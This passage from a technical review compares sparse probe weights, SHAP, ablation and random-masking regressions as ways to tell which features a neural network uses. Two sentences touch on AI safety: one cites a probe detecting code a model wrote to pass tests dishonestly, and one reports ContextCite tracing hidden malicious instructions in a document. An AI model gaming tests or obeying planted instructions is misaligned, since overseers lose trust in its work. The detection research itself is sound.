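In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested the weights of a sparse probe. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, using 32,768 latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. About 1,400 latents had nonzero weights, and 116 of those fired on at least 5% of sentences. They increased the strength of each of these 116 latents separately at the last token and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

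The size of a latent's weight was a poor predictor of the size of its effect. The rank correlation was 0.096 (approximate 95% interval −0.09 to 0.27), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although with only 116 latents a modest relationship remains possible. Signed weights had a higher rank correlation with signed effects, at 0.410 (0.25 to 0.55), so latents with positive weights tended to favour "wonderful" and latents with negative weights tended to favour "awful".

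The weak result for size may be partly due to mismatched units. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each latent in proportion to its typical strength, so latents that usually fire strongly received larger increases, but probe weights tend to be smaller for such latents. Multiplying the weights by typical strength would have made the comparison of sizes fairer without changing the signs. They also tried equal increases, but only on 20 latents at a time, too few to determine whether the mismatch contributed to the weak result.

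They also tested SHAP, a standard method for dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs. For a linear probe, a latent's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in a background sample. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, better than the weights alone, but −0.054 with their direction. Both averages come from the same kind of sentence, so the sign of the difference is largely chance, which would explain why the scores did not predict direction. The size of the difference still reflects how much a latent varies, and as in the Gemma study, including information about activations helped.

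The weights in this test came straight from the penalised fit. Refitting might not have changed the correlations much, because rank correlations depend only on the order of the weights. Refitting a least-squares probe would keep that order if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but real latents are correlated and differ in variance, so the order could change.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also built 100 minimal pairs, sentences that differ by one known change in sentiment. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a short clause containing one. They then checked whether each method gave higher scores to latents whose activations had changed than to randomly chosen latents. The probe's weights had an AUC of 0.503 for deletions, which is about chance, and 0.610 for insertions. SHAP's AUC was 0.792 for insertions but only slightly above chance for deletions.

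The weights were unlikely to do well on this test because they are the same for every sentence, so they cannot show which latents responded to a particular edit. The researchers also ablated each latent in the edited sentence, which allows a more relevant comparison. The rank correlation between the weights and the effects of ablation was −0.10 for deletions and 0.17 for insertions.

The pairs also showed a weakness in the measure of the model's behaviour. The difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so even a perfect list of the latents that GPT-2 uses for sentiment would correlate imperfectly with effects on this pair of words.

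### Removing the penalty from a dense probe

No published experiment appears to compare the weights of a bootstrapped or refitted sparse probe with the effects of interventions. The closest is by Emneby and colleagues, who compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression on all the coordinates of an activation vector. Their probes are dense and involve no selection, but the experiment shows what can happen when a researcher removes a penalty.

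These experiments used two models. One was a small transformer that predicts sequences generated by a process with three hidden states, and the probe's target was the probability of each state given the sequence so far. The other was Llama-2-7B, with a person's year of birth as the target. The Llama experiment copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation vector to another's and tested whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match.

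If the later layers were linear and the probe's weights were proportional to the readout, this swap would transfer the whole difference in output between the two people. The swap is therefore a reasonable test of the weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained directions specifically to make such interventions work. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Model | Direction | Error in predicting the target | Error after intervention |
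|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Least squares predicted the target best in both models, but interventions along its direction had almost no effect. For Llama, the error without any intervention is 13.7, and intervening along the ridge direction roughly halved it. The ridge direction was within 26 degrees of the direction trained on interventions, while the least-squares direction was 85 degrees from it.

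Emneby and colleagues explain this by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions (principal components). Along each one, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares. Suppose the target has variance one and there are 8,000 prompts. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a least-squares weight of 0.5. Now take a direction with variance 0.0001 that is unrelated to the target. Its covariance in the sample is typically about 0.00011 by chance, so its weight is about 1.1, more than twice as large. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.495 and 0.011.

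Chance is not the whole explanation, because the small transformer's data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and so had no sampling error. Some low-variance directions in that model help predict the target even though the network hardly uses them, so a probe weight can be predictive without showing what the network reads. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this, because least squares still predicted new sequences about ten times better than ridge.

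As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each input's covariance with the target. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, they move from the filter toward the pattern. The ridge probe succeeded with a penalty that the researchers chose because it worked best in interventions, and for Llama a larger penalty made the results worse. Tuning the penalty for prediction could have produced a different direction.

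These results do not apply directly to select-and-refit methods, because a refit removes the penalty from a small set of features. In such a set, low-variance directions arise mainly from near-duplicate features, as in Lederer's simulations.

Other studies use refitted or sparse probes but do not compare the probe weights with the effects of interventions. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) selects network units with a lasso and refits them with ridge regression to predict the responses of neurons in the brain. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) selects latents on one part of the data and refits a probe to measure how many latents a concept requires. It tests their causal role in a separate step. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes switching off or doubling all the neurons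 that a lasso selects and comparing the result with random neurons from the same layers, which would test the list but not the individual weights. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) evaluates selected neurons by how well a second probe works when all other neurons are fixed at their averages, which measures how much information the selected neurons contain rather than what BERT does with them.

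A direct test would fit a lasso, its refit and a bootstrapped version to the same latents, then compare each set of weights with the latents' average gradients and ablation effects on a common scale.

### Where a network encodes a property and where it uses it

Some experiments compare locations in a network instead of individual weights. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each patch and for a summary token, which it uses to classify the image. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from these vectors. They also copied vectors between images with different counts to see whether the network's answer changed.

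In the middle layers, probes on object patches predicted the count poorly. But copying an object's patch from a two-object image into a one-object image that already had the same object in the same place changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on object patches were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer affected the answer. Probes on the summary token were accurate by the middle layers, although copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

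The final-layer patches are a real example of the copy that a network never uses. The middle-layer patches show the opposite error, in which a researcher might dismiss activations that matter because a probe performs poorly on them. The experiment replaced whole vectors, so it cannot show which features within a patch produced the effect.

Networks sometimes use the information that a probe can decode from them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they took the difference between its average representations of text and of images, and removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 reduced accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical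 expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect across the surrounding layers.

A probe along the same direction was also most accurate at layer 5, although it did well across layers 0 to 15. Probing would have identified the right layer here, but without clearly separating it from nearby layers. In another model, BAGEL, a probe along one such direction reached 73% accuracy, yet removing the direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Jiang likewise found that, in every pretrained model studied, the layer where a property was easiest to read differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

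Even at a single layer, equally accurate probes can point in different directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu (2026) sorted Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical questions into three types of failure. Classifying the failures with probe weights was correct 51.2% of the time, and with differences in mean activations 51.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was only 0.23 to 0.54, so researchers cannot use probe accuracy alone to decide which weights to interpret. Steering with either set left the model's accuracy on the questions about the same, so the interventions did not show that either was better.

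### When ablation gives the wrong answer

All these comparisons use the effect of an intervention as the standard for judging probe weights. This standard also has errors, which matter most when an intervention seems to have no effect.

**Missing or inactive latents.** Removing an SAE latent tests the SAE as well as the network. The SAE in the Gemma study left out about 21% of the activation's squared size, and removing latents cannot affect any part of the readout in that remainder. The loss can be much larger for a particular probe. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe on Qwen3-8B, which detects code written to pass tests dishonestly, and only 26% of its score survived in the SAE's reconstruction. Removing 50 latents changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the actual activations.

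Bal found a more extreme case in the toy network described earlier, where some latents never fire for the features they match. Removing such a latent has exactly no effect, even though the network does use the feature. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of the 22 features that the SAE recovered by the usual standard of a closely matching direction. In a poorly trained one, it happened for 3 of 18. (The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 matches, most of which did not meet that standard.)

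Setting the same latents to a value of the opposite sign, which the SAE never produces, strongly affected the matching features. In one case, the target feature moved 310 times as much as the other features on average. Ablation and steering led to opposite conclusions about the same latent. Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even by a looser standard, and one of those latents never fired when its concept was present.

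Suppose two neurons, $a$ and $c$, are copies that both equal 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, and the network computes the margin $M = \min(a + c,\, 1)$. On a positive review, removing one neuron leaves the margin at 1 because the other backs it up, while removing both lowers it to 0. Single ablations would therefore give each neuron an effect of zero. The gradient on that review would also be zero, because $a + c = 2$ is above the cap of 1. A probe that gave each neuron a weight of 0.5 would describe the network better than single ablations or the gradient.

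Real networks can have this kind of redundancy. Jiang removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case tested, so the property was still available to the model. Jiang also removed directions repeatedly until no linear probe could find the property. This test showed that representations that had seemed unimportant supported most of the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in an early and a late group of layers in Emu3, which they interpret as redundant copies.

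Removing features in groups, as Tiwari and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but a group can have a small effect even when its members have large ones, because their effects can cancel. Removing 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, while removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the extra latents moved the margin in the opposite direction.

Interventions can also exaggerate a feature's role, because setting it to zero or adding a large amount to it may create a combination of activations that never occurs in practice. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that such changes can activate pathways the network does not normally use. To reduce this risk in Llama, Emneby and colleagues copied only values that occur naturally for another person. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, which rules out a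 general breakdown but not a subtler change in how it reached the answer.

Steering barely changed overall accuracy in the medical study, but it changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in three runs that Ming Liu examined more closely. Removing the mean-difference direction for one type of failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. These experiments cannot show whether the model needs that direction itself to reason correctly or whether the direction is entangled with other computations the model needs.

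A null result may also come from estimating the wrong direction. In a larger version of Chameleon, Zhang and colleagues first computed the difference direction between text and images without giving the model real images. Removing that direction had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they recomputed the direction using real images, removing it harmed navigation 33.2 points more than logic.

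Before interpreting a null result, it is safest to check that the intervention can produce an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set such a check in advance for its steering method. The method failed, and the paper drew no causal conclusion from it in either direction.

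## When refitted weights do measure what a system uses

The weights of a sparse linear model can show what a system uses if the model is itself the system, if it predicts the network's own output instead of a label, or if the researcher switches features on and off at random before fitting it. A more accurate fit cannot make a probe's weights match the readout.

### When the sparse model is the classifier

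Suppose a film website uses a sparse probe to sort its reviews. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the gradient of the score with respect to each feature is that feature's weight. Setting a feature to zero lowers the score by its weight times its strength. In the earlier example where the probe computes $a - b$ and the network ignores $b$, the website's probe does use $b$ and would be less accurate without it.

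The classifier makes its decisions with the shrunken weights, so shrinkage is not an error here. Refitting would produce a different classifier, whose new weights would describe it just as exactly.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) built classifiers of this kind by keeping every layer of existing networks except the last and fitting a new final layer with the elastic net. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an accurate final layer needed only about 20 of the 2,048 available features for each class.

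They then tested how well a short list of features accounts for each classifier's accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent with all the features, with only the largest-weighted ones (10 for ImageNet and 5 for sentiment), and with only the remaining features.

| Task | Final layer | All features | Largest-weighted only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
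| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Sentiment | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

The dense layer's weights are also exact, but its five largest sentiment weights account for almost none of its accuracy. A short list of the largest weights is a good summary of a classifier only if the classifier has few other weights.

Wong and colleagues also showed people pictures of five features that a classifier used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight, and asked them which of three photographs the classifier would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Five features make up a much larger share of a sparse layer than of a dense one, which probably explains much of the difference.

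The sparse layer's weights do not describe the original network, which combined the same features differently. For example, Wong and colleagues replaced the final layer of a model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without bias against particular groups. The new, sparse classifier treated words for religions and nationalities as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the cut-off. This test confirms the problem only in the sparse classifier, and the original model would have to be tested separately.

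### Editing the features a classifier relies on

The weights of a final layer also don't show how earlier layers compute its inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed SHIFT, a method for finding unwanted features throughout the network. They trained linear classifiers on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

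SHIFT works as follows.

1. Use gradients to estimate how removing each SAE latent would change the classifier's loss, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect these latents and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the marked latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the final layer on the same biased data.

The researchers marked 55 of 67 latents for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage accuracy at predicting profession, overall and on the group where the classifier did worst.

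| Classifier | Pythia: overall | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: overall | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| After removing latents | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| After removing latents and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

Removing the same number of random latents changed almost nothing. With retraining, SHIFT is a select-and-refit method in which a person selects the latents. The refit can use biased labels because the classifier has lost most of its access to gender. However, gender is easy to find in a biography because of words such as "she", and a person may miss a subtler unwanted signal.

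Marks and colleagues chose the latents by their estimated effects on the classifier rather than by how well they predict the label, so the list is a guide to what the classifier uses.

### Predicting the network's own output

To explain the original network, one can fit the same kind of regression to the network's margin $M$ instead of the human label. In the earlier example, the network outputs $2a$ and never reads the clean copy $c$, yet a regression on the label puts all its weight on $c$. A regression on the margin recovers the readout exactly, with a weight of 2 on $a$ and 0 on $c$.

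This works if the margin is a linear function of the features and the usual conditions for least squares hold: the combined contribution of any omitted features is uncorrelated with the included ones, and no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others.

When the regression includes every feature that affects the margin, it has no label noise to average out, because the network always gives the same output for the same text. With $p$ features and a constant, $p+1$ suitable texts determine the weights exactly. Any error in predicting the margin on new texts shows that a condition has failed, but a regression with the wrong weights can also predict perfectly. If $c$ were identical to $a$, a regression on $c$ alone would predict the margin perfectly while putting all the weight on a feature the network never uses.

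Selection can still leave out features that affect the margin. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, the lasso would keep only the irrelevant feature even if the label were a network's output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive exactly what goes wrong when the conditions fail. Let $\rho$ be the change in output that a regression predicts for some intervention, and let $\alpha$ be the average change that the network's gradients predict. Then

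$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e ,$$

where the three terms measure different errors.

**Curvature ($s$).** The regression's slope can differ from the average gradient. Suppose a latent $x$ is 1 on a tenth of texts and 0 on the rest, and the margin is $x^2$. The regression gives a weight of 1, but the average gradient is only 0.2. The weight does equal the drop in the margin when the latent is switched off on a text where it fires. The term $s$ is zero if the margin is linear or the features follow a normal distribution, but latents that are usually zero don't follow one.

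Leaving out a feature that the system uses can bias the refitted weights, a problem known as omitted-variable bias. For example, if the margin is $2a$ and $c$ always equals $a$ in the data, a regression on $c$ alone predicts that raising $c$ by 1 will change the margin by $\rho = 2$. The actual change is $\alpha = 0$, because the margin depends only on $a$.

**Covariance ($e$).** The network may be most sensitive on the texts that ablation changes most. Suppose a latent fires with a strength of 10 on a tenth of texts and doesn't fire on the rest, and the margin's slope is 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. The average strength times the average slope is $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, but ablation lowers the margin by 10 on a tenth of texts, which is 1 on average.

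Guo and colleagues measured these errors in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They regressed the log-probability of the answer on one latent direction at a time. For directions chosen by a standard feature-importance method, the median gradient effect was 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression weight across the models. When they steered the models slightly along directions with large regression weights, the output changed almost exactly as the gradients predicted. When they ablated single latents, the gradients predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the regressions did so in 17% to 35%.

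These regressions were easy to fault because each used only one direction and read only the last token. They therefore predicted no change for a latent that fired only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction. The test groups also had at most 11 prompts. A regression on many features and thousands of texts could do better, but Guo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to it too. If the texts' activations never vary in some direction, those activations and the outputs alone cannot determine what happens when an intervention moves the activations in that direction.

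Gradients do not have this limit, and computing them takes one backward pass per text, so a researcher with full access to the network has little reason to estimate the readout by regression. But when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum strength, the gradient prediction was off by more than half its size for most latents.

### Switching features on and off at random

Regression is much more useful when the researcher controls which features are present. Suppose the researcher chooses one text and $d$ features, then runs the network on that text repeatedly. In each run, the researcher keeps feature $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and otherwise removes it. Let $m_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and let $F(m)$ be the network's output. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts $F(m)$ from the mask $m$.

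Because the masks are independent, their covariance matrix has zeros off the diagonal and $p_i(1-p_i)$ on it. With unlimited runs, the least-squares weight is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_i, F)}{p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

The covariance is $E[m_iF] - p_iE[F]$. Splitting both averages into runs with the feature on and runs with it off gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_i, F) = p_i(1-p_i)\big(E[F \mid m_i = 1] - E[F \mid m_i = 0]\big),$$

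and so

$$w_i = E[F \mid m_i = 1] - E[F \mid m_i = 0] .$$

The weight is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off, even if the network is nonlinear. Because the researcher sets the masks at random, this difference is also the average causal effect of having the feature on.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives this result in game theory, where the features are players who can join a coalition. When every player joins with probability one half, the weight is the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof of that case. An exact calculation would need all $2^d$ combinations, so *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) solves the regression approximately from a small sample.

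Thresholding and refitting suit this design because it removes most of their earlier problems. Masks for different features are uncorrelated, so leaving out one feature adds noise but does not change what the other weights estimate. If every feature has the same keep rate $p$ and the lasso minimises half the average squared error, it shrinks every selected weight by $\lambda/(p(1-p))$, and refitting restores that amount. Random masks also provide the independent inputs on which BoATS did well.

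These properties are exact only with unlimited runs. With $n$ runs, two masks typically have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.03 for 1,000 runs. Selecting and refitting on the same runs can still cause selection bias. Drawing new masks for the refit avoids this bias and requires no new labels.

### How the mask rate and the replacement value matter

A feature's weight depends on how often the other features are on. The table shows the weight of one feature in three simple networks that output 1 or 0. The last column shows the effect of an ordinary ablation, which removes one feature and leaves the rest on.

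| The output is 1 when | Others on half the time | Others on 90% of the time | Others always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two features is on | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both of two features are on | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| At least two of three features are on | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |

Random masks reveal backup features that single ablations miss. But at a keep rate of one half, the regression gives the same weights for all three networks, even though the features back each other up in one and depend on each other in another. Repeating the regression at a different keep rate would distinguish the networks. One could also add products of masks to the regression, as Marichal and Mathonet do to measure interactions.

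Removing half of a network's features may leave it unable to do the task, so the weights would describe a broken network. Removing only a few keeps it closer to normal but makes the weights less precise. Their standard error is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the regression leaves unexplained. For the same $\sigma$, removing 2.5% of features gives a standard error 3.2 times as large as removing half.

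"Off" also needs a definition, because replacing a feature with zero and replacing it with its average can have very different effects, as the earlier neuron example showed. Where a researcher inserts the zeros also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, from GPT-2 small. One set a head's output to zero before the layer mixed the heads together. The other zeroed values after the mixing, which doesn't isolate a single head. The correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

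### LIME and ContextCite

LIME, the best-known method of this kind, selects features and then refits their weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain a single prediction by any classifier. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, or greys out patches of an image, and records the classifier's output. It gives more weight to versions that are close to the original, uses the lasso to select $K$ words or patches, and then estimates their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues call this selection and refitting K-Lasso.

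LIME's masks are not independent, because it first draws the number of words to keep at random and then chooses which ones. If that number is equally likely to be anything from none to all, the masks for any two words have a correlation of 1/3, before LIME weights the samples for closeness. This correlation biases the refit when words are left out. With ten selected words and a linear classifier, the refit adds a twelfth of every omitted word's weight to each selected word's weight. If 60 omitted words each have a weight of 0.1, each selected weight is too high by 0.5. Independent masks would avoid this bias.

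*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses independent masks to find which sentences in a document led a language model to produce a given statement. The method removes each sentence with probability one half, records the log-odds the model gives the statement, and fits a lasso. One example used 32 runs for 98 sentences. Least squares on all the sentences would have no unique solution with so few runs, but the lasso could work because only a few sentences mattered. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

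ContextCite does not refit, so its weights are still shrunk, though the shrinkage can be small. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens, with a penalty of 0.01. With many runs and masks coded as 0 and 1, that penalty would lower each weight by only 0.04 in log-odds. With 32 runs, however, chance correlations between masks are typically about 0.18, and some are much larger. These correlations make the shrinkage less predictable and would make a refit on many sentences noisy.

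LIME and ContextCite show which parts of the input a system uses, but not which internal features. The same regression works for internal features if the masks are applied inside the network.

### Masking parts of the network

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, randomly ablated internal components, such as the filters of an image classifier or small groups of a language model's parameters, and fitted a separate linear regression to the results for each input. They tested this method, COAR, by predicting the outputs for new random ablations.

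| Network | Components | Runs per input | Share removed | Correlation with actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34. Single ablations measure each component's effect with all the others intact, whereas the test removed 5% of the components together. Even COAR's correlation of 0.65 means its weights explained only about 42% of the variation in the output. The rest came from interactions between components and errors in the weights.

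When Shah and colleagues halved the components' activations in ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero, they got similar weights, which still predicted the effects of zeroing. The weights also helped to change a network's behaviour. In a classifier trained to call any image with a small blue square an airplane, removing 25 filters chosen using the weights raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

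COAR takes a lot of computation because it estimates a weight for every component. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduce the computation by assuming that only a few components matter. They remove random sets of attention heads from Llama and Qwen models, measure accuracy on a task such as school mathematics, and use the lasso to find the heads whose removal lowers accuracy the most. In theory, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of measurements proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, and in practice the method needed up to 50 times fewer measurements than removing heads one by one. Finding five heads among 1,024 by testing every remaining head at each step takes about 5,100 measurements, which a fiftyfold reduction would bring down to about 100.

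Each measurement runs the model on a set of questions (100 for mathematics). The researchers got more stable results when they removed every head about equally often, because a head that is rarely removed gets an imprecise weight. They also assume that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. The weights would have the same meaning without this assumption, but strong interactions between heads would add noise and require more measurements.

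Removing the five heads whose removal was estimated to do the most harm lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. A model that kept only the selected heads did poorly, so those heads are necessary but not sufficient.

Bair and colleagues use the lasso weights only to rank heads and do not refit them. One could also estimate the size of each head's effect by refitting the selected heads' weights with least squares on a new set of random masks.

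The same approach could work for SAE latents, and it would only need to cover the latents that fire on a given review, since switching off the others changes nothing. If 200 of 16,384 latents fire, three runs per latent would take 600 runs of the network, compared with about 49,000 for the full dictionary. Each review would need its own runs.
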